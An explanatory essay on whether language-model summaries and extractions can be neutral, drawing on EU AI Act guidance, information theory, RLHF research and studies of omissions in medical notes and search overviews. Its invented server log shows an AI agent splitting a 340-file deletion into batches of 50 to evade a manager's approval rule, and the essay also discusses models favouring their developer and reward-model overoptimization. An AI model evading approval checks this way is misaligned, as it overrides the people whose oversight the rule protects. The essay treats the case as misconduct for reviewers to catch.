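# Whether summarization and extraction by language models are ever content-neutral

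## What summarization and extraction do, and four meanings of "neutral"

Summarization turns a text into a shorter one that keeps what matters. Extraction pulls specified items out of a text, such as dates, names, quotations or the fields of a table. Clerks and reporters have long done both. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now do both for news articles, court files, asylum interviews and the activity logs of other AI systems.

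*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of summarization, which is condensing a source, such as a long document or a video recording, into something shorter that preserves "salient information". No source comes with its salient parts marked, so somebody or something has to judge what is salient, and that depends on what the reader wants the text for. This is a difficulty for the view, which people tend to hold, that summarizing is mechanical and that someone who reads only the summary knows less than someone who read the whole source but believes nothing different.

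### How a language model condenses a text

The text, log or recording to be condensed is the source. The summarizer is the language model together with its prompt, the written instructions that it receives along with the source. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the source and the prompt, it computes for every token in its vocabulary a probability that this token comes next. It picks one, usually a likely one and often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it produces a token that marks the end. For a source x, a prompt q and a summary y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole summary is a product of these steps:

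P(y | x, q; θ) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The probabilities depend on the source, the prompt, everything the model learned in training, and the words already written. An opening sentence about a success, for example, makes some second sentences more likely than others. Nothing in the formula carries content across from source to summary. Training makes a good model follow its source closely, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will. Reducing the randomness is useful for making the output more repeatable, but the model may then make the same questionable choice every time.

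Summarization and extraction produce three kinds of output. An abstractive summary is a shorter text in the model's own words, and it is what most people get when they ask a chatbot to summarize something. An extractive summary consists of passages copied from the source. Extraction returns only the items that someone specified in advance. A model asked for quotations still generates them token by token and can get them slightly wrong. A system can avoid this by having the model list sentence numbers and ordinary software copy the sentences, but users still have to trust the model's choice of sentences.

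### Additions, omissions and framing

An unsupported addition, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is anything in the output that the source does not support. This definition covers true statements as well as false ones, which is disputed. Liu and colleagues separate fabrication from legitimate context, such as a science writer's explanation of a technical term that the original paper did not explain. They argue that checking a summary only against its source unfairly penalizes human writers, who more often add context on purpose, whereas models more often make things up. Their objection is fair if the aim is to grade writing. But someone who relies on a summary to learn what a log records cannot distinguish a true statement that was added from one that is in the log.

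An omission is something in the source that the output leaves out although it matters to the reader's purpose. The definition includes the reader's purpose because every summary leaves things out, since a short text cannot preserve every distinction in a long one. Leaving the weather out of the minutes of a budget meeting, for example, does not count as an omission.

Framing is selection, emphasis and wording that favour one interpretation of the same facts. The standard reference is a 1993 article by Robert Entman in the *Journal of Communication*, and Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) build on it in *Frame In, Frame Out*, a study of news summaries by language models. They label a summary as framed when it presents the article from an identifiable perspective, for instance by using evaluative words or assigning blame. One example is a BBC story about mislabelled meat. The human-written summary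 reports a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary begins "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi regard both as compatible with the facts. A check for false statements would find little wrong with either, but the second opens by giving the reader a judgement of the events.

### Four tests

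"Neutral" can mean at least four things, and people who call a summary neutral rarely specify which.

- The no-addition test asks whether the source supports everything in the output.
- The fair-coverage test asks whether what remains reflects the weight and balance of the source.
- The same-decision test asks whether a reader of the output would decide as a reader of the source would.
- The independence test asks whether the output stays the same when the summarizer changes, or when some detail changes that should not matter, such as a person's name.

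An invented example shows how far apart these can come. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer, works on a company's file server and leaves this log:

1. 14:02. Operator asks agent to free 200 GB by 15:00.
2. 14:03. Agent opens deletion policy: deleting more than 50 files at once requires a manager's approval.
3. 14:05. Agent asks manager to approve deletion of 340 files.
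4. 14:20. No reply. Operator writes that the deadline stands.
5. 14:31. Agent deletes the 340 files in seven batches, none larger than 50.
6. 14:33. Free space is up by 210 GB.
7. 14:40. Accountant reports 12 missing invoices.
8. 14:42. Agent finds the 12 invoices on its list of deleted files and tells operator.
9. 14:55. Agent restores the 12 invoices from backup.
10. 15:10. Manager replies and refuses approval.

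A reviewer of the agent's conduct must decide whether the agent may keep deleting files. Suppose the company withdraws that permission from any agent that works around an approval rule. Anyone who read the full log would withdraw it because of line 5. Each of the three summaries below is two sentences long and contains only true statements.

Version A: The agent freed 210 GB on the file server, ahead of the deadline. It also restored 12 invoices that were among the deleted files.

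Version B: The agent deleted 340 files in seven batches, each small enough to escape the rule on managerial approval. Twelve invoices disappeared, and the manager later refused approval.

Version C: With a deadline close, the agent asked a manager to approve deleting 340 files, got no answer, and deleted them in batches too small to need approval. The manager later refused approval. The agent freed enough space and restored 12 invoices it had deleted.

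| Summary | No-addition | Fair-coverage | Same-decision | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Passes | Fails: no trace of the approval rule | Fails: the agent keeps its permission | Needs a comparison |
| Version B | Passes | Fails: no request for approval, no deadline, no restored invoices | Passes | Needs a comparison |
| Version C | Passes | Passes | Passes | Needs a comparison |

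Version B is slanted against the agent but still leads the reviewer to the right decision, so it passes a test that checks only the decision. It fails if the company instead wants to know whether its operators put agents under unreasonable pressure, because it leaves out the deadline. Even version C fails if the company wants to know whether the agent checks its own work, because it doesn't indicate that an accountant noticed the missing invoices. A summary can therefore pass the same-decision test for one purpose and fail it for another, and whoever wrote the summary may not have known the purpose.

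An extractive summary that copied only lines 6 and 9 would be accurate word for word but would still give the same impression as version A. A table of fields would not settle everything either, because a "files lost" field could hold 12 or 0, depending on whether a restored file counts as lost.

The independence test can't be applied to a single summary, so the last column stays open. Filling it in would require running the same log through several summarizers, or running one summarizer on versions of the log that differ in one detail. A good detail to change is the agent's developer. If a summarizer produced version A for agents from its own developer and version B for a competitor's, each summary would pass a fact-check, and the problem would be visible only when the two were compared.

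*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) calls a technology neutral when it does not further its manufacturer's goals beyond what also benefits the user. Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's troubles more favourably than other companies', but Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The task was open-ended discussion, and some prompts asked for a recommendation, so the result does not carry over directly to summaries. It is still a reason to test whether summaries vary with the company that developed the summarizer.

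### Where law and policy assume neutrality

The assumption that condensing is neutral also appears in legislation. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts heavier duties on AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, asylum and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a system from these duties if it meets one of four conditions and does not profile people. One condition is that the system performs a "narrow procedural task", and another is that its task only prepares for someone else's assessment.

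*Recital 53*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reasoning. Its examples of a narrow procedural task include a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which is extraction. Its examples of preparatory work include indexing, text and speech processing, and translation. Such systems qualify because they do "not have an impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". This criterion is very nearly the same-decision test, and lawmakers have assumed that whole types of task pass it.

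The recital does not mention summaries, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, do. The Commission's list of exempt preparatory tools includes a system that transcribes or translates asylum interviews or produces "neutral summaries for the file", so long as it gives no advice on next steps and suggests no outcome. A system loses the exemption if, for example, it introduces elements that the applicant did not state, assesses credibility or connects the statements to the legal framework. These are all things a summary might add. The Commission gives no example of a summary that loses the exemption for leaving something out, though a missing date of arrest could plausibly harm an applicant as much as an invented one.

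Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission is stricter. A tool that pulls location data from a phone counts as neutral if it returns every piece of data without preferring any. A tool that organizes a case file may not rank the material or omit any of it. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A summarizer does something close to this whenever it keeps one statement and drops the next, though it doesn't show the labels. By the standard the Commission applies to phone data, no summary of an interview could be neutral.

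The draft treats courts differently again. A system that only transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, but the Commission warns that this could change if it also summarizes or selects the key arguments. Yet summarizing published judgments in a searchable database counts as a narrow procedural task. Some of this variation arises because the Commission judges preparatory work mainly by how close it is to the final decision. It is harder to see why summarizing an asylum seeker's own interview would count as far from the decision on their claim.

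The Commission does want the exemptions read narrowly, with attention to whether a system materially influences the outcome, so an authority could still object to a summarizer that changes decisions. It would need evidence that the summarizer does so. The provider makes the initial assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, keeps the provider's duty to document that assessment and simplifies the registration of exempt systems. The rules for the sensitive uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The guidelines are still a draft, and the European Commission notes in them that they would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

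Britain, outside the EU, already uses a summarizer of this kind. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts with a language model. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) calls it "an aid to case working". Officials must still read all the evidence before they decide a claim. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tool, reports that pilot evaluations found 9% of the summaries too flawed to use and that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the output. The 9% can only count flaws that somebody noticed, so it might not have included a summary like Version A of the server log.

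AI companies differ in what they write about this. Finke and Casper quote a DeepSeek document from 2025: "The technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application." OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as one way of steering. So OpenAI accepts that selection can influence a reader. But the prohibition depends on an agenda, and a summarizer without one could still produce version A if it habitually put what got done first.

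None of this, including the invented log, proves that real summaries go wrong. That takes evidence of which of the four tests language models fail when they condense real texts, how often they fail, and whether the failures lean in one direction. An official who reads a thousand summaries with scattered errors will make some mistakes in each direction, and a second reader may catch a few of them. If all thousand soften the same kind of fact, the mistakes add up, and comparing the summaries with one another will not expose them.

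## Why a summary has to choose, and how a model learns what to keep

Some old results in information theory, statistics and economics suggest that even a better summarizer could not replace versions A and B of the server log with a single version that suits every reader.

### The cost of leaving something out

Engineers who compress sound and pictures rely on a theory that Claude Shannon founded, called rate-distortion theory. It deals with how few bits a description can use if the receiver will put up with some damage. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their textbook on information theory, give the answer as

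R(D) = min I(X;Y), over all p(y|x) with E[d(X,Y)] ≤ D

X is the source and Y the shortened version. The function d(x,y) measures the damage done by replacing x with y, E takes the average, and D is the highest average damage the receiver accepts. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The minimum is over every possible way of turning sources into shortened versions, so R(D) is the least information Y can carry about X while the average damage stays within D.

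Somebody has to choose the distortion measure d, because the source does not determine it, and a convenient choice can be a bad one. Cover and Thomas give the example of squared error, which is popular because it is simple. Shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, although a listener would hear almost no difference.

Suppose a log has 101 entries. All are routine except entry 57, which records that an agent copied customer data to a private account. A reader of the summary has to guess whether each entry was routine. One measure gives every wrong guess a penalty of 1, while another gives a false alarm a penalty of 1 and a missed violation a penalty of 1,000.

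| Summary | Cost if all errors count the same | Cost if a missed violation counts 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "Everything was routine." | 1 | 1,000 |
| "Treat every entry as suspect." | 100 | 100 |
| "Entry 57 was a violation, the rest routine." | 0 | 0 |

The two measures rank the first two summaries in opposite orders. Under the first measure, one error in 101 is an error rate of 0.99%, so R(D) is zero for a receiver who tolerates 1%. This means the summarizer could write "everything was routine" without reading the log.

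The third summary is short and incurs no penalty under either measure. If each entry has a 1 in 101 chance of being a violation, an exact description of such a log takes about 8 bits on average, the size of one typed character. A good summarizer would always write the third summary for a log this simple. But real logs contain many kinds of unusual entry, such as a retried password, a late reply or a file in the wrong folder, and two sentences can't hold them all. Cover and Thomas work out the best compression for a comparable case, a source made up of several independent quantities that vary by different amounts. It uses no bits on the quantities that vary less than a certain cutoff, so the receiver learns nothing about them.

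They also point out that averaging the error over all entries is a choice, and that someone might care about the single worst error instead. Their theorem doesn't directly cover that case, which is roughly the position of a reviewer looking for one violation. There is also no agreed distortion measure for the meaning of English prose, so we can't use the theory to calculate how much a real summary loses. But as in the theory, measuring what a summary loses requires first deciding how much each loss matters.

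### Reports that serve every decision

Statisticians call one report a garbling of another if someone could produce it by deleting, merging or scrambling the other's contents, without looking at the world again. In 1951, the American statistician David Blackwell proved that one report is at least as useful as a second for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

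A summary written only from a log adds no information to it, so an ideal reader never decides better with the summary than with the log. The summary is as good as the log for every decision only if a reader can recover, from the summary alone, everything in the log that bears on any of those decisions. A summary that only removes repeated lines can meet this condition, but one that drops a relevant fact can't, because the fact will matter for some decision.

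Most pairs of reports can't be ranked in Blackwell's sense, because which report is more useful depends on the decision to be made. Versions A and B of the server log are such a pair. B is more useful to a manager deciding whether the agent may keep deleting files, because it mentions the approval rule, while A is more useful to an accountant deciding whether to reconstruct 12 invoices, because it mentions that the agent restored them.

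Blackwell makes the large assumption that the reader has unlimited time and attention. Someone with one afternoon to read 40,000 lines of log may well decide better from a summary than from the log, which is why people want summaries. But that reader still depends on what the summarizer kept, so this doesn't show that one summary can suit every purpose.

### Honest reports that persuade

Selection can also influence a reader who knows how it works. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but chooses whom to call, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert.

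With no evidence, the judge acquits everybody, since innocence is more likely. With an investigation that settles every case, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all the guilty and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, she puts the chance of guilt at exactly one half, and in the model she then convicts. (With slightly fewer innocent people in the group, she would strictly prefer to convict.) She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

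The judge decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. With full information, she would have decided every case correctly. The prosecutor told no lies, yet only the prosecution benefited from the investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow do not let the prosecutor hide a result once it is in, so the parallel is with a fixed rule about what to report rather than with a cover-up. A summarizer is close to such a rule, because its weights and prompt are set before the log arrives. Suppose it always mentions how a task ended but mentions broken rules only when they caused visible damage. Its summaries can all be true, and reviewers will still approve more agents than they would after reading the logs. Unlike the judge, readers of these summaries seldom know the reporting rule, so they can't allow for it.

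### What the reader already knows

People who built summarization systems reached similar conclusions from practice. Karen Spärck Jones, a British pioneer of the field, argued in the 1990s that the design of a summary has to start from the situation it is for, its audience and how they will use it, which she called purpose factors. A user who asks a chatbot to "summarize this" doesn't specify any of these.

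Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, includes the reader in a formula. Peyrard treats a text as a collection of small units of information. For unit i, dᵢ is its share of the source and kᵢ is its share of what the reader already knows or expects. Of two units that are equally prominent in the source, the less familiar one should count for more. Of two that are equally familiar, the one more prominent in the source should. Together with two technical conditions, that the information measures add up in the usual way and that the weights sum to one, these requirements leave only one form:

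importance of unit i = (1/C) · dᵢ^α / kᵢ^β

C makes the weights sum to one. The exponents α and β set how heavily prominence and novelty count, and the theory does not specify their values.

Suppose that nightly backups make up 20% of a log, the deletion of a client's folder makes up 1%, and both exponents are 1. An administrator fully expects the backups (k = 0.2) and hardly expects the deletion (k = 0.001), so the formula gives 0.2/0.2 = 1 for the backups and 0.01/0.001 = 10 for the deletion. For a newcomer who finds both equally unfamiliar (k = 0.01), it gives 20 for the backups and 1 for the deletion. The same log therefore has nearly opposite ideal summaries for the two readers.

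If β were zero and α were 1, the reader would drop out of the formula and each topic would get the same share of the summary as it has of the source. Peyrard calls such a summary unbiased with respect to the source, and it is probably the closest the theory comes to content-neutrality. It would give the violation in the 101-entry log about 1% of the space, which is less than a word in a two-sentence summary. Even with the reader and the exponents fixed, many equally good summaries are possible when many units have about the same importance, as Peyrard notes.

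### Neutrality for a stated purpose

Despite these arguments, a summary can still be neutral in a more modest sense, relative to a stated purpose. The purpose determines, at least roughly, how much it matters to lose each piece of information, and people who disagree about much else can check whether the summary meets it. For example, if a company asks whether an agent got approval before deleting more than 50 files, a summary of the server log that answers no and explains how the agent avoided the rule is neutral in a useful sense for that question.

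There is some evidence that telling a model what to keep helps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had GPT-5.4-mini condense 300 management discussions from companies' quarterly filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each company's prospects were good, neutral or bad, from the full text and from the summary. When the prompt asked for the most important facts, the judgement flipped in 31.5% of cases. When it asked for the details needed to interpret each point, such as comparisons and caveats, the rate fell to 21.2%, with the same summarizer and length limit. For transcripts of calls with investors, the rate fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%. When the models reread the full filing, 7.0% of judgements flipped, so summarizing still changed many judgements even with the better instruction.

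Copying a single unambiguous field is much closer to neutral than writing a general summary. If someone asks when the agent deleted the files, any competent system will return 14:31, no matter who built it or who reads the answer. The person who wrote the request still chose to ask about the time and not the missing approval, but anyone can read the request and object to that choice. In a general summary, the model's weights determine most of what is included, and nobody can read the criteria from the weights.

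### How training settles what to keep

A language model first learns what to keep in a summary during pretraining, when developers adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text. Such collections contain research papers with abstracts, news stories with headlines, and forum posts that end in "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary. A model that predicts these texts well has learned what their writers tended to keep, whether or not those were good choices.

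Developers then train the model further. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarize with a method that has had a lasting influence. They started with about 123,000 Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries, and first trained models to imitate those summaries. They note that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.

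So they hired raters to read posts and choose the better of two summaries, and collected almost 65,000 such choices. On these they trained a second model, the reward model, which gives a summary y of a post x a score r(x,y). Its training minimizes

loss = −E[log σ(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋))]

where y₊ is the summary that the rater preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred summaries score well above the rejected ones. Finally they used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to adjust the summarizer so that its outputs earned a high reward:

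R(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the new summarizer writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model trained by imitation. The second term penalizes the new model for differing from the old one, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with this method, to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but much of it remained after correcting for length. The summaries improved most in their coverage of important information.

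"Important" here means important to the raters. Stiennon and colleagues told them to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, was clear and accurate, and served the post's purpose, as well as its brevity and style. Raters were to give more weight to qualities near the top of the list, but had no "hard and fast rules" for trading one off against another. Two raters agreed on 72% of the comparisons in the training data, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reward model turns these judgments into one score per summary. In Peyrard's terms, the raters' knowledge and interests replaced those of the eventual reader.

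Training on raters' preferences can make summaries more accurate, because raters who have the source in front of them can notice when a summary presents one party's opinion as a finding. In one of the published samples, two models summarized a *Daily Mail* story about a family removed from a plane because of a crying toddler. The smaller model's summary ended "The incident was later determined to have been justified." The larger model attributed that view to the airline. The first summary scored 4 out of 7 for accuracy, and the second scored 7.

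But the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against an earlier version of it by training a series of summarizers with penalties of different strengths. People liked the summaries better after light training. As training continued, people liked the summaries less and less while the predicted scores kept rising, until the scores and the raters' preferences ran in opposite directions. One person had summarized a post as a 28-year-old man in San Jose wanting to learn gymnastics. The over-trained model wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to mention damage to long-term fitness. For a post about a broken fridge, it described a landlord who "stubbornly postponees" the repair. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the rough gist survives, but nearly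 all the samples they print contain someone behaving stubbornly and a plea for help.

Milder errors are harder to notice because no single summary looks broken. When raters compared a summary with an improved, shorter version, they preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, because it was biased towards length. A summarizer trained on its scores would learn to write somewhat more than people want.

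Most reward models still rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for learning from pairwise choices, according to Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They used 1.8 million votes between chatbots to test the formula's main assumption, that one score per option is enough to predict every comparison. Votes between two versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, probably because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Bakshi and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that reward models have the same problem. If so, training on pairs of very similar summaries could exaggerate the importance of small differences between them.

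### How well models' choices match people's

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured what models trained in these ways keep. They asked models to summarize 581 texts (abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers in astrophysics and computational linguistics, and transcripts of meetings) in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and tracked what disappeared as the limit shrank. For each kind of text, they used a list of questions that a summary might answer, such as which treatment a trial tested, and checked how much of each answer survived. Eighteen people with training in the relevant fields rated the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5.

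Across 13 models from 2023 and 2024, the correlation between what the summaries kept and what the experts rated as important averaged 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Summaries made of randomly picked text scored 0.22, and the best model scored 0.35.

This is partly because the experts disagreed among themselves. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but at only 0.26 for linguistics papers and 0.16 for astrophysics, so no summarizer could have agreed closely with all the experts in those last two fields. But the models also did poorly on meetings and trials, where the experts agreed more. For instance, all three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the top mark for importance, while the rating inferred from the models' summaries was about 2.5 out of 5.

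For astrophysics papers, the mismatch was in the other direction. The summaries gave a lot of room to the broader context of a study (4.6 out of 5), which the experts rated at 2.4. Two of the five experts gave it the lowest mark because specialists could supply the context themselves. This is Peyrard's point about prior knowledge, and it suggests that the models were writing for a less expert reader, although the prompt did not mention an audience. However, the experts rated questions and did not write summaries, and people may keep different things when they write.

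When Trienes and colleagues ran the same model several times, its ranking of the questions hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.98. Random selection scored 0.92 on the same measure, though, so the high correlation is weak evidence of consistency. A stricter comparison, of which individual claims each summary included, found agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80 between runs of one model. Models from the same company were not reliably more alike than models from different companies, and the newer and larger ones tended to agree more with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Someone who uses a second company's model to check for omissions may therefore find that it leaves out many of the same things.

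Asking a model what it considers important is also a poor way to predict what its summaries will keep. The models' ratings of the questions had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what their summaries kept. GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' fairly well, with a correlation of 0.53, but the correlation between its summaries and the experts' ratings was 0.25.

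## Comparing summaries with their sources: what is added and what is left out

The no-addition and fair-coverage tests both require annotators (people or programs) to compare a summary with its source. To find additions, annotators split the summary into single claims and search the source for support for each one. For example, version A of the server log summary begins "The agent freed 210 GB on the file server, ahead of the deadline." That sentence contains two claims, one about the amount of space and one about the time, and lines 1 and 6 of the log support both. To find omissions, annotators list the points from the source that a summary should contain and check which are missing.

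Omissions are harder to find than additions, partly because the source is longer than the summary and so there is more to read. A reader can see an unsupported claim in the summary and question it, but nothing there shows where a fact is missing. Annotators must also decide which points matter before they can count any as missing. Two people who agree about everything in the server log may still disagree about whether a summary needs to mention the accountant in line 7.

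*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared 75 answers from each of four models with experts' answers to questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made nothing up and distorted nothing. Yet each of the four models left something out in between 64 and 68 of its answers, and the models tended to leave out the same things. 62 of GPT-5's answers also included points from the papers that the experts had not mentioned. If the researchers had used GPT-5's answers as the standard, they would have counted those points as omissions by the experts.

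### Both kinds of error in medical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked medical notes against consultation transcripts in both directions. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare prompts for GPT-4, which wrote the notes from the transcripts. Two annotators, from a group of 50 doctors, looked for support in the transcript for every sentence of a note. They also judged whether each sentence of the transcript was clinically relevant and, if so, whether the note contained it. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

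| | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 (notes) | 49,590 (transcripts) |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of all the sentences in the transcripts, including any greetings and small talk that no doctor would write down, so it understates how much relevant material was left out. Omissions were so much more common than additions that the notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major additions, even though, as Asgari and colleagues stress, each addition was more likely to be major (44% against 16.7%).

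Of the 191 additions, 82 were fabrications, the most common kind, and 56 were negations, in which the note contradicted something clinically relevant from the consultation. Major additions were most common in the section of the note that sets out the patient's plan, which other staff may act on without having heard the conversation.

The prompt made a large difference to how much the notes added and left out. One prompt warned the model that every decision was "life or death", and the 25 notes written with it had 4 major additions and 24 major omissions. A later prompt dropped the warning and specified what to record, such as the dose and frequency of each medicine and any symptoms that the doctor had ruled out. The notes written with that prompt had 1 major addition and 10 major omissions. Another detailed prompt, which made the model fill in a fixed set of fields, led to 2 major additions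 and no major omissions. Having the model list the facts first and then write the note from the list led to 25 major additions and 47 major omissions.

The overall rates therefore mix good prompts with bad ones. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes such notes, and they tested only one model, which is now old. Their addition rate of 1.47% is also the lowest published figure for medical summaries, and the highest is 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for such studies. Differences in what researchers count as an error probably explain some of that gap.

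### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short answers, written by a language model from web pages, that appear above the search results. More than two billion people see them, and Google has described them as generally free of the hallucinations that affect other such systems. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews. They had a language model split the Overviews into claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited.

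Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims, the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%, and 7.0% did not appear in any cited page. Xu and colleagues label the last group "omitted", but these claims are additions, since they are in the Overview and not in its sources. In one contradicted claim, an Overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

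The 11.0% figure is probably too high. The researchers could not read the social media and video pages that many Overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some other pages, such as weather forecasts, had changed by the time the researchers collected them. Still, an Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a low error rate affects many readers. By the researchers' count, only 42% of Overviews had support for every claim.

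The model that listed the Overviews' claims for checking also made more omissions than errors. Two people compared its lists with the original text of 100 Overviews. They found 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 listed, and 273 facts that the model had failed to list, so those facts were never checked. Xu and colleagues did not measure what the Overviews leave out of their sources, which would have required deciding what was important on about eight web pages per Overview.

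### Conclusions that grow in the summary

A summary can also add something without introducing any new fact, by stating a finding more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. Annotators marked a text as having a broad conclusion if it did at least one of three things:

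- It described a result as true of a whole category, without a number or a specific group ("parental warmth is protective").
- It reported a result in the present tense, as a standing fact, rather than in the past tense, as something that happened in a study.
- It recommended a course of action.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and these omissions made its claim broader than the abstract's conclusion.

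The table gives the number of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

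The study's best-known figure is that the three worst models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, not counting the 20 abstracts that already had a broad conclusion. Asking for accuracy made every model that got both prompts, except Claude, overgeneralize more. Across all the models, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant will think of one, but they did not test this. The medical notes suggest that naming the details to keep works better than asking for accuracy in general.

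Most of the errors also go in the same direction. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3. Someone who read many such summaries would become too confident in medical research.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with the summaries that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, which does not mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. For example, if 65 of 100 texts in one group and 20 of 100 in another had broad conclusions, they would be a little over three times as common in the first group, but the odds ratio would be about 7.4 (65/35 divided by 20/80). The comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but no Claude model. Experts writing for other experts are also a demanding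 benchmark, and university press offices might have done worse than the experts.

Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions where the abstracts had 20, and that difference might well have been significant in a larger sample.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models do this because raters in training may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, which would fit how reward models turn raters' preferences into a score. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another explanation. It found that laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpreted general statements about research differently, so models may read such statements more broadly than the scientists who wrote them intended. Neither explanation has direct support from an experiment on summaries.

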